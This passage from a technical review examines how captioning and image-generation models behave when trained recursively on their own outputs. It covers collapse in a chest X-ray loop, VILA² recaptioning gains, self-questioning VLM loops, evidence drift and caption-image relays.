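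CHAIR has the same weakness with negated objects. The mistake is more serious in a loop, because a negated word can become more frequent every generation as the captions become more uniform. The graph then looks just like that of a growing hallucination.

So the pneumothorax result is not good evidence that a captioning loop amplifies an invented object. It doesn't rule this out either, since a few reports may well have described collapsed lungs that weren't there. A radiologist could settle the question by reading all of the last model's distinct reports, which would take an afternoon. He et al. had two physicians edit 100 documents, but these were discharge summaries from a text-only loop. The physicians rewrote 57% of the text in the first generation and 88% in the last two.

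### Omission, fabrication and false denials

Without the pneumothorax figure, the main evidence on fabrication is the stable rate of about 20%. He and colleagues define this as the share of reports with phantom findings or anatomically impossible descriptions, but they don't explain how they identified these reports. The rate is also hard to reconcile with their finding that only 4.8% of the last model's reports described anything other than a normal image. At least three-quarters of the reports with fabricated content must also have counted as normal, so either most of the fabrications were not diseases or one of the two classifications was imprecise.

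Even if the 20% is correct, the errors could have changed from random to systematic while their overall rate stayed the same. The baseline reports were nearly all different, so their fabrications could be different too. By generation 4, each distinct report covered an average of about 110 images, and a fabrication in one of them would recur every time the captioner used that report. He and colleagues did not track individual fabrications, so we don't know whether the errors became systematic.

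The broad conclusion that the captioner mostly failed by omitting disease still looks right. But in a radiology report, unlike an ordinary caption, an omission often produces a false statement. Radiologists are expected to say what they have ruled out, so a captioner that stops reporting pneumothorax writes "no pneumothorax", which is false for a patient who has one.

In that sense, systematic false denials did become more common over the generations. An equivalent error would be writing "there is no fork" beside a picture of a fork. A count of invented objects would miss these denials, and a keyword count that ignores negation would score them as correct detections.

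### Text-only loops

The same paper includes a text-only experiment that closely resembles the X-ray one. He and colleagues gave GPT-2 models real lists of a patient's medications and diagnoses and had them write discharge instructions. As with the X-rays, the inputs stayed real, but each generation learned from text written by the previous one. The overlap between the patient's information and the instructions fell by 99.1%, and the share of the patient's discharge medications included in the instructions fell by 69.1%. These models sampled their words, so a captioner can probably learn to ignore its input even without beam search.

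But closed loops don't always shrink a model's vocabulary. When He and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, this way on 1,000 eye-clinic notes, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. Like the X-ray captioner, it lost real content as medical terms became rarer, but it also produced many more irrelevant words, which the researchers describe as hallucinations.

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on Wikipedia passages, with the model's previous generation writing 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text. After each round, they tested it on questions about history, geography, religion and general facts. When the text was partly synthetic, the model's accuracy fell, but it still answered fluently, in the right format and often with high confidence.

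For example, one question was about Spanish motives in the Americas. At first, the model correctly chose the expansion of Spanish territory, with a probability of 99.9%. When trained on 25% synthetic text, it had switched to "Escaping oppression at home" by generation 6, with a probability of 93.6%. When trained on only synthetic text, it eventually produced gibberish.

Here, a wrong answer replaced a right one, so the loop produced a false claim, whereas the X-ray captioner mostly produced a denial. The test format encouraged this because the questions listed the possible answers and did not let the model decline to choose one. The X-ray captioner could safely default to "no acute findings". A captioner of everyday photographs probably falls somewhere in between, depending on how much detail it is told to include.

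Keisha and colleagues also found that accuracy on questions about religion fell about 15 times more slowly when the training text was about religion. But a narrow subject isn't enough to prevent collapse, since the X-ray loop covered only one subject and still collapsed.

### Remedies that were not tested on the captioner

He and colleagues tested three remedies: mixing in real data, using more synthetic data, and filtering. They used a GPT-2 model that wrote reports without seeing an X-ray, and an image generator that drew X-rays without captions. They tested none of the remedies on R2GenGPT.

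For the text model, each generation normally trained on 5,000 reports. The vocabulary started at 3,611 words, and perplexity on real reports (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) started at about 5.4:

| Training data in each generation | Words used by generation 4 | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| Only synthetic | 62 | 211.5 |
| Only synthetic, growing to 25,000 reports | 84 | 346.6 |
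| 25% real | 43 | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 93 | 8.1 |

Adding 25% real reports almost restored the model's ability to predict real text. Larger shares helped a little more, with a perplexity of 6.8 at 50% and 6.2 at 75%. Adding more synthetic data made prediction worse. Yet the model with 25% real reports wrote with even fewer distinct words than the one with none. A model may assign reasonable probabilities to real text and still write formulaic text, so the two measures can differ, but adding 25% real reports does not seem to have preserved diversity.

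The filter kept the 75% of synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, and favored unusual cases among the real reports. He and colleagues emphasize that it more than doubled the vocabulary compared with unfiltered mixing, but the resulting 93 words are still less than 3% of the original 3,611. If the filter were used for a captioner, it would pass a well-written normal report whether the patient was healthy or had a collapsed lung, because it doesn't check reports against images.

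The image generator gave similar results. More synthetic images barely helped, and a filtered mix with 25% real images came close to the image quality of an unfiltered mix with 50%. The generator learned from images alone, so these results don't show how either remedy would affect false captions.

Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. The composite safety score falls by 70% according to the text, but by 55% according to the scores in a figure caption (0.843 and 0.381). With 25% real data, the ratio of the text model's perplexity on real reports to its perplexity on its own output is 7.7 in one passage and 5.5 in another. The collapse is far too large to be an arithmetic error, but the paper is a poor source for exact rates.

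### How much this says about ordinary captioning

The X-ray loop was close to a worst case. Unlike most real chains, it had no human data after generation 0, and its captioner never improved between generations.

The restart matters more here than it would for everyday photographs. A general captioner usually begins with an image encoder that has already learned from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, so it can recognize a fork even if the latest captions leave it out. R2GenGPT's encoder had not already learned to recognize pneumothorax. Once the reports no longer differed between sick and healthy patients, the next generation had nothing to learn the difference from.

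Chest X-rays also look much alike, and a stock normal report is largely correct for many of them, so a captioner can reach a fairly low training loss while making little use of the image. No single caption would work as well for a collection that includes laid tables, airplanes and dogs. But a narrow set of photographs within such a collection might behave more like the X-rays. If most pictures of laid tables include a fork, the captioner might default to "a plate with a fork beside it", which would add a fork to pictures without one rather than leave an object out.

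The size of the experiment probably contributed too. Wang and colleagues trained R2GenGPT on 270,790 examples, about 28 times as many as He and colleagues used. More reports would have given rare findings a better chance of surviving the first round, but would not have corrected a bias towards normal reports.

The experiment therefore shows that real images don't guarantee accurate captions when everything else in the loop comes from the captioner. But general captioners may not collapse in the same way. VILA², a general-purpose VLM, improved when it recaptioned its own training images.

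## Captioners that improve by recaptioning their own training images

Fang and colleagues had VILA², a general-purpose VLM, rewrite captions in its own training data for four rounds. Most of its test scores rose over the first two or three rounds and then levelled off. As in the chest X-ray loop, the images were real and each model trained on its predecessor's captions. But VILA² also kept the original web text beside the new captions, and every round ended with the same training on questions and instructions. This study is the main evidence that a captioner can train on its own captions without hallucinating more, although the gain on the standard test of object hallucination is so small that it could be noise.

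### How the loop worked

In each round, the team built a new model in the usual way, from a pretrained image encoder and language model (Llama 2). They first trained the layer that connects the two, then pretrained that layer and the language model on web data, and finally fine-tuned the model on 1.8 million examples, including several public datasets of questions and answers about images.

The first model pretrained on COYO, a collection of web images, with their original texts. It then wrote new captions for those images, and the second model trained on those captions. The second model wrote captions for the third, and so on. Every model started from the same pretrained encoder and language model.

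The team used 5% of their pretraining data and recaptioned half of the COYO images in that sample. The full COYO set had 25 million images, so each round probably rewrote about 625,000 captions. The rest of the pretraining data never changed. It included the other half of the COYO sample, web pages that mix text and images, and the detailed ShareGPT4V captions, which derive from GPT-4V. Those captions probably helped the first model write descriptions of about 100 words, even though COYO's own texts average 12.

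The captioner received a request for a detailed description, picked at random from three. One of the three included an instruction to describe only what the captioner could determine confidently from the image.

### Results by round

| Model | Words per COYO caption in its training data | POPE score | Spatial statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 12 | 84.2 | 73.5% |
| Round 1 | 101 | 84.6 | 75.1% |
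| Round 2 | 117 | 84.7 | 76.8% |
| Round 3 | 127 | 84.5 | 77.4% |
| Round 4 | 126 | 85.0 | not reported |

Scores on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image, rose by only 0.8 points in four rounds. Two of the paper's tables appear to describe the same round-one model, because seven of its eight scores are identical, but its POPE score is 84.6 in one and 85.0 in the other. That difference is half the total gain, so it is safer to conclude that object hallucination, as POPE measures it, stayed about level. This still matters because the training captions had become ten times longer, and longer captions usually contain more errors.

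The spatial test gives a clearer result. The model had to judge whether a statement such as "the cow is ahead of the person" was true of an image, and the team had kept this benchmark out of training. Accuracy rose in each of the three rounds they tested, and on a second version of the test it rose from 63.1% to 66.4%. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in hallucination, but the test measures how well the model judges statements it is given. A model that does this well could still invent relations in its own captions.

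Eleven evaluators, most of them PhD students, also compared captions for 200 images and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, without knowing where the captions came from. Captions from later rounds won 71.6% of comparisons with the original text, 54.6% with round one, 55.6% with round two and 48.3% with round three, so the improvement seems to have stopped at round three.

The preference over round one is slight. With one judgment per image, 54.6% would be only 1.3 standard errors above an even split. The evidence would be stronger if all eleven people judged every image, but Fang and colleagues don't report the number of judgments. The evaluators didn't count errors, so we can't calculate a hallucination rate for any round.

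### The basket and the "Bacardi" sign

One of the paper's examples gives the captions for one photograph over three rounds. The photograph's original text was "Boris Johnson riding on the street." In round one, the captioner added a basket that his bicycle didn't have. In round two, it left out the basket but misread a sign as "Bacardi". The round-three caption included neither the basket nor "Bacardi".

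The later captions for this photograph did not repeat either error. A basket is a reasonable guess for a city bicycle, and the captioner may have tended to add one. But a single photograph can't show whether the next model stopped adding baskets to bicycles in general or only to this one. The researchers also chose the example to illustrate improvement.

Other details kept changing. The cyclist's jacket is blue in round one, gray in round two and black in round three, so at least one of these captions is probably wrong. In another example, a tower has white walls in round one and red bricks in round three. The loop may have removed some errors and replaced others with new ones.

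### Keeping the original text

Fang and colleagues tested one possible reason for the improvement. In the first round, they trained one model on the new captions alone and another on the new captions with the original text attached:

| COYO text used for training | POPE | Science questions | Questions about text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 61.6 |
| New captions only | 81.0 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
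| Both | 85.0 | 71.0 | 62.5 |

Without the original text, POPE fell by 3.2 points while the other two scores rose. A developer who checked only general benchmarks could have missed an increase in object hallucination.

The original text adds names that the captioner can't supply, such as the cyclist's. It is less obvious why this should reduce object hallucination, since adding a true sentence to a caption doesn't remove a false "fork". Perhaps the web text slightly weakens the captioner's tendencies in the next model because it doesn't share them.

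The drop to 81.0 may also be partly chance. The team tried each of the three detailed requests separately, and the models scored 84.0, 84.6 and 85.0 on POPE. Judging by their length, the captions in those runs did not include the original text. If so, a model trained on a random mixture of the three requests should have scored near 84.5, and it is hard to see why it scored 81.0. The highest POPE score, 87.0, came from asking for a brief description, which the captioner answered with 90 words on average. The team didn't use that request in the loop because the other scores hardly improved.

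### Why VILA² improved and the X-ray captioner collapsed

The two loops differed in many ways at once:

| | Chest X-ray loop | VILA² |
|---|---|---|
| Human text after the first model | None | Original web text beside the new captions, plus other web pages |
| Further training in each round | None | The same 1.8 million fine-tuning examples |
| Captions from an outside model | None | ShareGPT4V |
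| Starting point of each model | Apparently the same pretrained parts | The same pretrained parts |
| Images recaptioned per round | All 9,781 | Probably about 625,000, half of the COYO sample |

VILA² tested only the effect of the original text, and only for one round. Human text alone may not be enough. In the text-only experiment that accompanied the X-ray loop, adding 25% real reports nearly restored the model's ability to predict real text, but its vocabulary still collapsed.

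Fang and colleagues instead favor the idea that the loop carries knowledge from fine-tuning back into pretraining. The first model pretrains on poor captions, then learns from better data in fine-tuning. Its new captions reflect what it learned there, so the next model is exposed to that knowledge earlier and across far more images. The fine-tuning data are the same in every round, so eventually little is left to pass back and the gains stop.

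Two results fit this explanation. First, training the first model for longer on the original data didn't help, and its POPE score fell from 84.2 to 83.9 after two extra passes. Second, new outside data produced further gains after the loop had levelled off. The team fine-tuned the round-three model on up to a million conversations about the positions of objects in 3D scenes, used it to recaption the images, and trained another model on the result. Accuracy on science questions rose from 71.5% to 72.9%, although two of the eight scores fell, by 0.7 and 0.9 points. But the team did not run the loop without fine-tuning, so how much fine-tuning contributed is a conjecture.

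Fine-tuning may also have kept the POPE scores steady without making the captions more accurate. The fine-tuning data include many short questions about images, similar to POPE's, with human answers. In every round, a model could relearn to answer "no" to "Is there a fork?" for an image without one, yet still mention a fork when captioning it.

Fresh starts can't be the whole explanation, because the X-ray captioner apparently had them too. They may help only when the pretrained encoder already recognizes what the captions describe. VILA²'s encoder had learned from web images and their texts, while the X-ray captioner's had not learned to recognize disease. VILA² also had far more images and a wider variety of them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

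The two teams also measured different kinds of damage. The X-ray researchers counted distinct words and missed diseases, while Fang and colleagues mostly measured the accuracy of answers after fine-tuning. VILA²'s captions could have become more uniform without lowering those scores. The paper prints six captions from the loop, of which five open with "The image captures" and five contain "a touch of". Six captions are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that repeated phrases should be counted in a larger sample.

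### A growing association could have gone unnoticed

Fang and colleagues did not track any particular false association, so their results don't rule out the growth of one. Such growth would barely change a POPE score. If a model went from answering every question about absent forks correctly to answering every one wrongly, its overall accuracy would typically fall by only about 0.6 points.

They also did not test for amplification by comparing the errors in each model's captions with those in its training captions. If they still have the captions from all four rounds, they could do this without a new experiment, for example by counting how often the captions from each round mention a basket on a bicycle that has none.

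### Later loops built on captions

Later projects have mostly added a way to choose among a model's own captions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Will Pre-Training Ever End?*, first fine-tuned a VLM on GPT-4o's descriptions of 35,000 images. The VLM then wrote several captions for each new image, and the team kept the one most similar to the others, or none if the captions differed too much. A new model pretrained on the selected captions, and on answers the VLM generated and selected the same way, did better than models pretrained with the usual methods.

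This selection should remove many random slips, because a caption that mentions a nonexistent basket is less similar to the rest if the other four don't mention it. But it could strengthen systematic errors, because if most candidates mention a fork that isn't there, the most typical caption probably will too. As with greedy decoding, an error in most captions could become nearly universal.

Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, trained a second model to score captions, using CLIP's measure of how well each sentence matched the image. Their captioner wrote 30 candidates per image, kept the highest-scoring one, and revised its weak passages. Fine-tuning LLaVA-Next-7B on these captions improved its results on eight benchmarks by an average of 15.87%. They ran only one round, and CLIP can easily miss a small invented object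 in a long description.

Restarting from a fresh model each round may not be essential. In *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025), each round continues from the previous model and uses new unlabelled images, but always mixes in the original instruction data. The paper describes steady refinement over repeated rounds. Like VILA², this loop has a fixed set of outside data to keep it stable.

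*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about false objects in captions. It trains a model to prefer some of its own outputs over others, and results improved over three rounds. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.0% to 27.6%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 14.3% to 8.2%. A score for general visual understanding rose slightly, from 32.5 to 34.6, so the model did not simply become less capable, though it may have named fewer objects. This training also differs from ordinary recaptioning because learning from preferences can penalize the model for naming an object, such as a fork, that isn't in the image.

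### VLMs that answer their own questions

Much of the recent work on self-training has moved from captions to questions. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a VLM, one to write questions about unlabelled images and one to answer them. The answering model responds to each question several times, and its most common response becomes the label, a guess used in place of a human answer. Training then rewards the model for giving that answer. The questioning model earns the highest reward when about half of the responses agree, so it learns to write harder questions.

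After each of three rounds, the team wrote questions about the same 200 images and tested all the models on them:

| | Round-one questions | Round-two questions | Round-three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's accuracy | 39.0% | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| Round-three model's accuracy | 49.0% | 47.5% | 45.0% |
| Estimated accuracy of the labels | 72% | 65% | 61% |

The answering model improved on every set of questions with each round, yet the share of correct labels in its training data fell by 11 percentage points. He, Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions. That probably explains part of it, but the original model's score fell only three points between the first set and the last, so the labels may have worsened for other reasons too. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model estimated the accuracy of the labels.

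A model can learn from labels that are often wrong, as long as the labels are more accurate than its typical single answer. If the model answers correctly in six attempts out of ten, the majority vote is right, and training on it makes that answer more likely. The same process reinforces an error the model makes in six attempts out of ten, such as reporting a fork that isn't there. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while some errors become more common.

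The effect on hallucination differed between models. On HallusionBench, a yes/no test of visual errors, the smallest of the three VLMs improved its score from 32.8% to 90.5% after three rounds. Guessing would give about 50%, so some of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. A second model's score rose from 66.9% to 92.3%, with a dip in between, and the third's fell from 87.2% to 74.6%.

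The general gains may also be smaller than they first appeared. He, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, VisPlay, improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 23.1% to 38.3% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, measured the same model at 49.7% before this training, and when they reproduced VisPlay, the model gained only 3.4 points.

Heng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EVE*, argue that learning from a model's own labels works at first but degrades as errors accumulate. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, found that people judged 24% of majority-vote labels wrong. Both teams use programs to produce the answers instead.

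Xu and colleagues observed a late collapse directly. They ran a similar loop on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the two roles taking turns more often, and measured its average score on seven benchmarks:

| Version | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent turns, no quality check | 48.2 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Long turns, no quality check | 48.2 | 49.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Full RISE method | 48.2 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

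Without a quality check, the share of questions that were valid and had correct labels eventually fell below 10%. The questioning model had learned an easy way to make answers disagree, by generating questions that required estimates nobody could make from a single image. The full method has the answering model reject bad questions and doubtful labels, and rewards the questioning model for covering neglected skills. Surprisingly, this self-checking worked fairly well. Measured against a stronger model's judgments, it caught about 90% of the bad examples, though about 30% of the examples it rejected were good.

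Short experiments can miss this kind of collapse, since the version that failed at step 60 had looked healthy at step 40. VILA² might not have collapsed even in a fifth or tenth round, because a captioning loop doesn't reward a model for producing confusing examples and VILA² had outside data in every round.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. Detailed captions are hard to check, so VILA² looks like an exception, though its gains were modest and stopped within three rounds.

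### Do the gains come from looking at the image?

A vision-language model (VLM) can give more correct answers without getting better at perceiving images. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in systems that improve by rewriting their own instructions while the VLM's parameters stay fixed. One such method, GEPA, tries out new instructions and keeps those that produce more correct answers on a training set. The researchers also had the VLM draw a box around the part of the image that supported each answer. They call it evidence drift when a change makes the answers more accurate but the boxes less accurate.

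In one example, the VLM was asked what a bus was made of and correctly answered "metal" with both the old and new instructions. With the old instructions, it put the box on the bus, but with the new ones, it put the box on a bicycle next to the bus. The new instructions gave "metal" as a sample answer to questions about materials, and with them the VLM kept answering "metal" even when the researchers blurred the image heavily. With the old instructions, blurring changed its answer to rubber or plastic.

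The team then measured how much of the improvement depended on the image. Across three VLMs, GEPA raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points, and 3.8 points of that gain remained when the whole image was blurred. For the smallest VLM, 7.1 of the 7.2 points gained remained. About half of the average gain therefore came from something other than seeing the image better, such as learning which answers were common.

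Jin and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding instructions that led to better boxes. They first had the VLM mark a region that supported the correct answer, then blurred that region to see whether the answer became less likely. If it did, they rewarded instructions for producing boxes that overlapped the region. Averaged over four VLMs and five kinds of images, accuracy rose from 58.7% with GEPA alone to 67.0%, and the overlap between the VLMs' boxes and human-drawn ones rose from 36.4% to 47.2%.

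The researchers didn't retrain any models, so the study doesn't show that a recaptioning loop causes evidence drift. They also didn't measure how often drift occurred. A VLM may also draw a box around one thing while basing its answer on another.

Still, the blurring test would be easy to apply to a loop like VILA². If a later model's advantage on POPE survived heavy blurring, the model would have learned which objects to expect rather than how to recognize them. The test could also reveal a growing false association. If a captioner mentions a fork just as often when the place beside the plate is blurred, it is relying on the rest of the scene, and the next model will learn to do the same from its captions.

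## Loops that pass through generated images

The chest X-ray and VILA² loops used the same images in every round, so a caption that named an absent object stayed wrong. In other loops, an image generator draws new pictures from the captions. If it draws an invented object, such as the birds in Shi and colleagues' airplane picture, the next captioner is right to mention it.

### A drawn fork over three rounds

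Suppose a loop starts with 1,000 photographs of laid tables, 600 with a fork and 400 without. The captioner mentions every fork that is there and adds one to 10% of the pictures without forks. The generator draws a fork whenever the caption mentions one, and never otherwise. Its pictures replace the photographs, and the same captioner describes them in the next round:

| Round | Pictures without a fork | Captions with a fork | False forks, judged by the picture described | False forks, judged by the original photograph |
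|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 640 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 360 | 676 | 36 | 76 |
| 3 | 324 | 708 | 32 | 108 |

The number of false forks nearly triples when the captions are compared with the photographs, even though the captioner hasn't changed. The captions match the generated images slightly better with each round, because fewer tables are left without forks and the captioner has fewer chances to add a false one.

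By round three, 76 of the 108 false forks are visible in the pictures. A person, an object detector or CHAIR would accept all 76. Identifying them as false requires the original photographs and a record of which photograph each picture came from. A developer who runs the whole loop can keep that record, but someone who later collects the pictures from the web can't recover it.

If a captioner mentions a fork that isn't in a photograph, and an image generator then draws the fork from that caption, the new picture and its caption are a correct example of what a fork looks like. Training the next captioner on that pair may do less harm than training it on the original photograph with the false caption.

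The harm comes from the higher share of laid tables with forks in the training data. A captioner whose image encoder can't make out thin objects has to guess from that share. It would mention a fork for about 71% of laid tables, including real ones, if trained on the round-three captions, compared with 60% if trained on correct captions of the photographs.

Real generators don't follow captions this exactly, and an error can form in two steps. *Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a relay in which the generator, asked for a cow, drew an animal that looked partly like a pig, and the captioner then called it a pig. A generator working from that caption would be prompted to draw a pig instead of a cow.

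The loop hides omissions in the same way. If the captioner misses a fork in the original image, the generator will probably leave it out of the new one, and the caption will then be complete for the new image.

### Ten generations of BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran ten-generation loops with the captioner BLIP-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They first trained each model on its own output, then added a frozen partner (a model of the other kind that never changes), and finally trained both models together.

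None of these studies measured object hallucination. They scored the variety of the output, its resemblance to human captions or real images, and the match between captions and images. These scores can't show whether hallucinated objects became more common.

Hu and colleagues used only 1,000 images and captions from COCO and trained all of a model's parameters for 2,000 steps per generation. The captioner passed over the data 32 times and the generator 16 times, so both had plenty of opportunity to memorize it. Each generation also seems to have continued from the previous model, whereas VILA² started afresh every round. Errors could therefore pass through the parameters as well as the data.

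For comparison, they trained one copy of each model on the human data throughout and another only on the output of the original, pretrained model. The second copy's data were synthetic but never came from a retrained model.

### The captioner alone: more words and worse grammar

BLIP-2 trained on its own captions of real COCO photographs at every generation. By generation 10, it used about 200 more distinct tokens on the test images than the copy trained on human captions, and about 100 more than the copy trained on the original model's captions. In the X-ray loop, by contrast, the vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. Both captioners used beam search, so the decoding method alone can't explain the difference.

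Hu and colleagues suggest that varied images make the captions more varied. This would fit the X-ray result, since chest X-rays look much alike. But a vocabulary can also grow because the text is degrading, as happened with the language model trained on eye-clinic notes. The captioner's perplexity rose sharply and its sentences became less grammatical.

The match between captions and images improved at first. The CLIP score peaked at generation 3 and then declined slowly. CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases, rose until generation 5. Hu and colleagues conclude that a short loop can improve the match, and they attribute the gain to captions that name more of the right objects. That explanation is possible. The captions' grammar was getting worse, but this would hardly have lowered the CLIP score because CLIP is not very sensitive to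 grammar.

Four other measures of similarity to human captions fell faster than in the comparison runs. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the captions kept their meaning and lost fluency. The drop in one of the four, SPICE, doesn't fit that explanation well, because SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions and largely ignores the wording. The score could have fallen because the captions contained more false details, because they contained true details that people had left out, or because the sentences were too garbled for the program to analyze. Checking the objects in the saved captions against COCO's labels would help show which explanation is right.

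### The generator alone: simpler pictures and a gender shift

When Stable Diffusion trained on its own images with the captions unchanged, the variety of the images fell four times as fast as in training on real images, while the CLIP score kept rising. Hu and colleagues explain that the generator stopped drawing objects and fine details that the captions didn't mention. The backgrounds gradually disappeared.

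The rising CLIP score, which a developer might welcome, partly reflects pictures that contain less. If a photograph shows a table with glasses and a tablecloth but no fork, and its caption mentions a plate and a fork, a later generation might draw just the plate and fork. The caption would then fit the generated picture better than it fitted the photograph.

This loop also produced the clearest example of a specific association shifting over the generations, though it concerned gender and not an invented object. Hu and colleagues removed captions with gendered words from the training data. They generated 100 pictures with each model of people in each of ten occupations, and used a classifier to label the people as male or female. By generation 10, the pictures had generally shifted towards women, even in occupations where the original model already produced mostly women.

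Color seems to have caused the change in gender balance. The images became more saturated with every generation, and Hu and colleagues suspected that the generator associated strong colors with women. When they reduced the saturation after each round, the gender balance in most occupations moved back towards its original level. So a small, consistent shift in one feature had also changed an unrelated one, and the captions would not have revealed this.

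### Frozen and co-trained partners

With a frozen partner, the loop passed through a captioner and an image generator, but only one of them was trained. When the generator was training, a frozen BLIP-2 wrote a new caption for each generated picture. When the captioner was training, a frozen Stable Diffusion drew a new picture for each caption, so the loop no longer used the real photographs. In joint training, the partner also trained on the synthetic pairs before it produced new captions or pictures.

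The table gives the results at generation 10. FID measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so a lower figure is better. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training data | Image error (FID) | Caption overlap (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the original model only | 242.1 | 0.039 |
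| The model's own latest output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| The same, relabelled by a frozen partner | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| The same, with both models trained | 312.5 | 0.009 |
| Own output mixed with that of a newer frozen model of the same kind | 194.2 | 0.071 |

Joint training gave the worst result for both models. Hu and colleagues argue that a frozen model acts as an anchor, whereas two models that adapt to each other reinforce each other's errors. The gap in FID is large enough to take seriously, but the captioning result is weaker. All the BLEU scores are very low, partly because BLIP-2's captions were much longer than COCO's from the start. The scores also varied so much between groups of test images that the ranges with and without a frozen partner overlap. That variation comes from the choice of test images, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

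Comparing the first two rows separates the effect of recursion from that of synthetic data. Training repeatedly on the original generator's pictures gave an FID of 242.1, and letting each generation make new pictures raised it by only 11 points. For the captioner, recursion cut the BLEU score by more than half. Compounding appears to have mattered more for captions than for images in this experiment.

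Some of the frozen captioner's benefit may come from changing the captions' wording, rather than from how well it describes the pictures. Hu and colleagues also tried keeping the old captions and adding a fixed phrase to the front. "Synthetic image of" lowered the generator's FID from 253.2 to 244.5, and a bare "#" lowered it to 245.2. They suggest that any new wording helps, because the generator is no longer trained to connect the original captions with increasingly distorted pictures. Relabelling with the captioner did better than either prefix, but up to a third of its gain might come from the new wording alone.

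The last row, which added Flux.1 for images and MiniCPM for captions, shows the largest improvement. Hu and colleagues credit the diversity of models, but both additions were also newer, and their better output may explain much of the gain. Adding a frozen model from the Stable Diffusion family lowered the FID to 207.3.

Freezing one model in the loop can keep that model's biases from growing, but it can't remove them. The captioner in the three-round example was also frozen, and the number of false forks still rose from 40 to 108. A frozen generator would keep drawing whatever forks the captions mention, which makes the image match the caption but leaves the false fork in the caption.

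*DoraCycle* (Zhao, Mao and Shou, 2025) trains one model to both caption and generate images, using complete cycles from image to text to image and from text to image to text. The loss compares the end of each cycle with its beginning. If a cycle begins with a real photograph of a table with no fork, and the model adds a fork to the caption and then draws it, the final picture differs from the photograph, which raises the loss. In Hu and colleagues' joint training, each model learned from synthetic pairs without this comparison.

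### Where relays end up

A relay involves no training, so any drift must come from biases that the models already have.

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran the largest relay experiment, published in *Patterns* as *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They chose 100 prompts that were as different from one another as possible. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from each prompt, LLaVA described the image in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran each prompt for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, which gave 700 trajectories.

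One trajectory began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious red room. None of the original scene remained, even though each caption could have been a fair description of its picture.

In all the trajectories, the captions moved far from their starting prompts and settled into a steady pattern after about 20 rounds. The final captions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Only one group, domestic scenes and food, would include a laid table. Higher temperatures made the captions vary more from round to round but led to much the same motifs.

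The number 12 is a rough summary, because a clustering program will divide any collection into groups, and the best number of groups depends on the method. Hintze and colleagues found between 14 and 20 groups when they analyzed each temperature separately. The motifs also may not be permanent. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 but sometimes switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*.

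A simple model explains how very different beginnings can lead to the same place. Let $s_t$ be the share of pictures with a fork in round $t$. Let $f$ be the chance that a picture without a fork becomes one with a fork after one caption and one drawing, and let $o$ be the chance that a fork disappears. Then

$$s_{t+1} = (1-o)\,s_t + f\,(1-s_t),$$

which settles at $f/(f+o)$. If $f$ is 10% and $o$ is 5%, two-thirds of the pictures end up with forks, whether all or none of them had one at the start. After 20 rounds, less than 4% of the initial difference remains. The relay forgets its starting pictures and ends up reflecting the two models' habits.

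Hintze and colleagues compare this to experiments in which a story drifts towards what people expect as they retell it from memory. Hintze attributes much of the drift in the relays to the training data, because the motifs resemble what people like to photograph. The instructions may also have contributed. The captioner had to describe every picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which probably favored dramatic subjects, such as lighthouses, over plain ones, such as tables.

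To find out which model mattered more, the team ran 40 prompts through every pairing of four generators and four captioners. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed between rounds, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. The captioner may cause most of the drift, since its captions determine what carries over to the next round, but the team measured drift by comparing the texts of successive captions. A captioner that varies its wording would therefore appear to drift more even if the pictures stayed the same.

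### From an unspecified person to a young woman

In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tracked particular associations as content passed between a captioner and an image generator. LLaVA-NeXT described thousands of photographs of people showing an emotion or doing an activity, using at most 60 words for each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 then generated a new picture from each description. The main runs made only this one pass.

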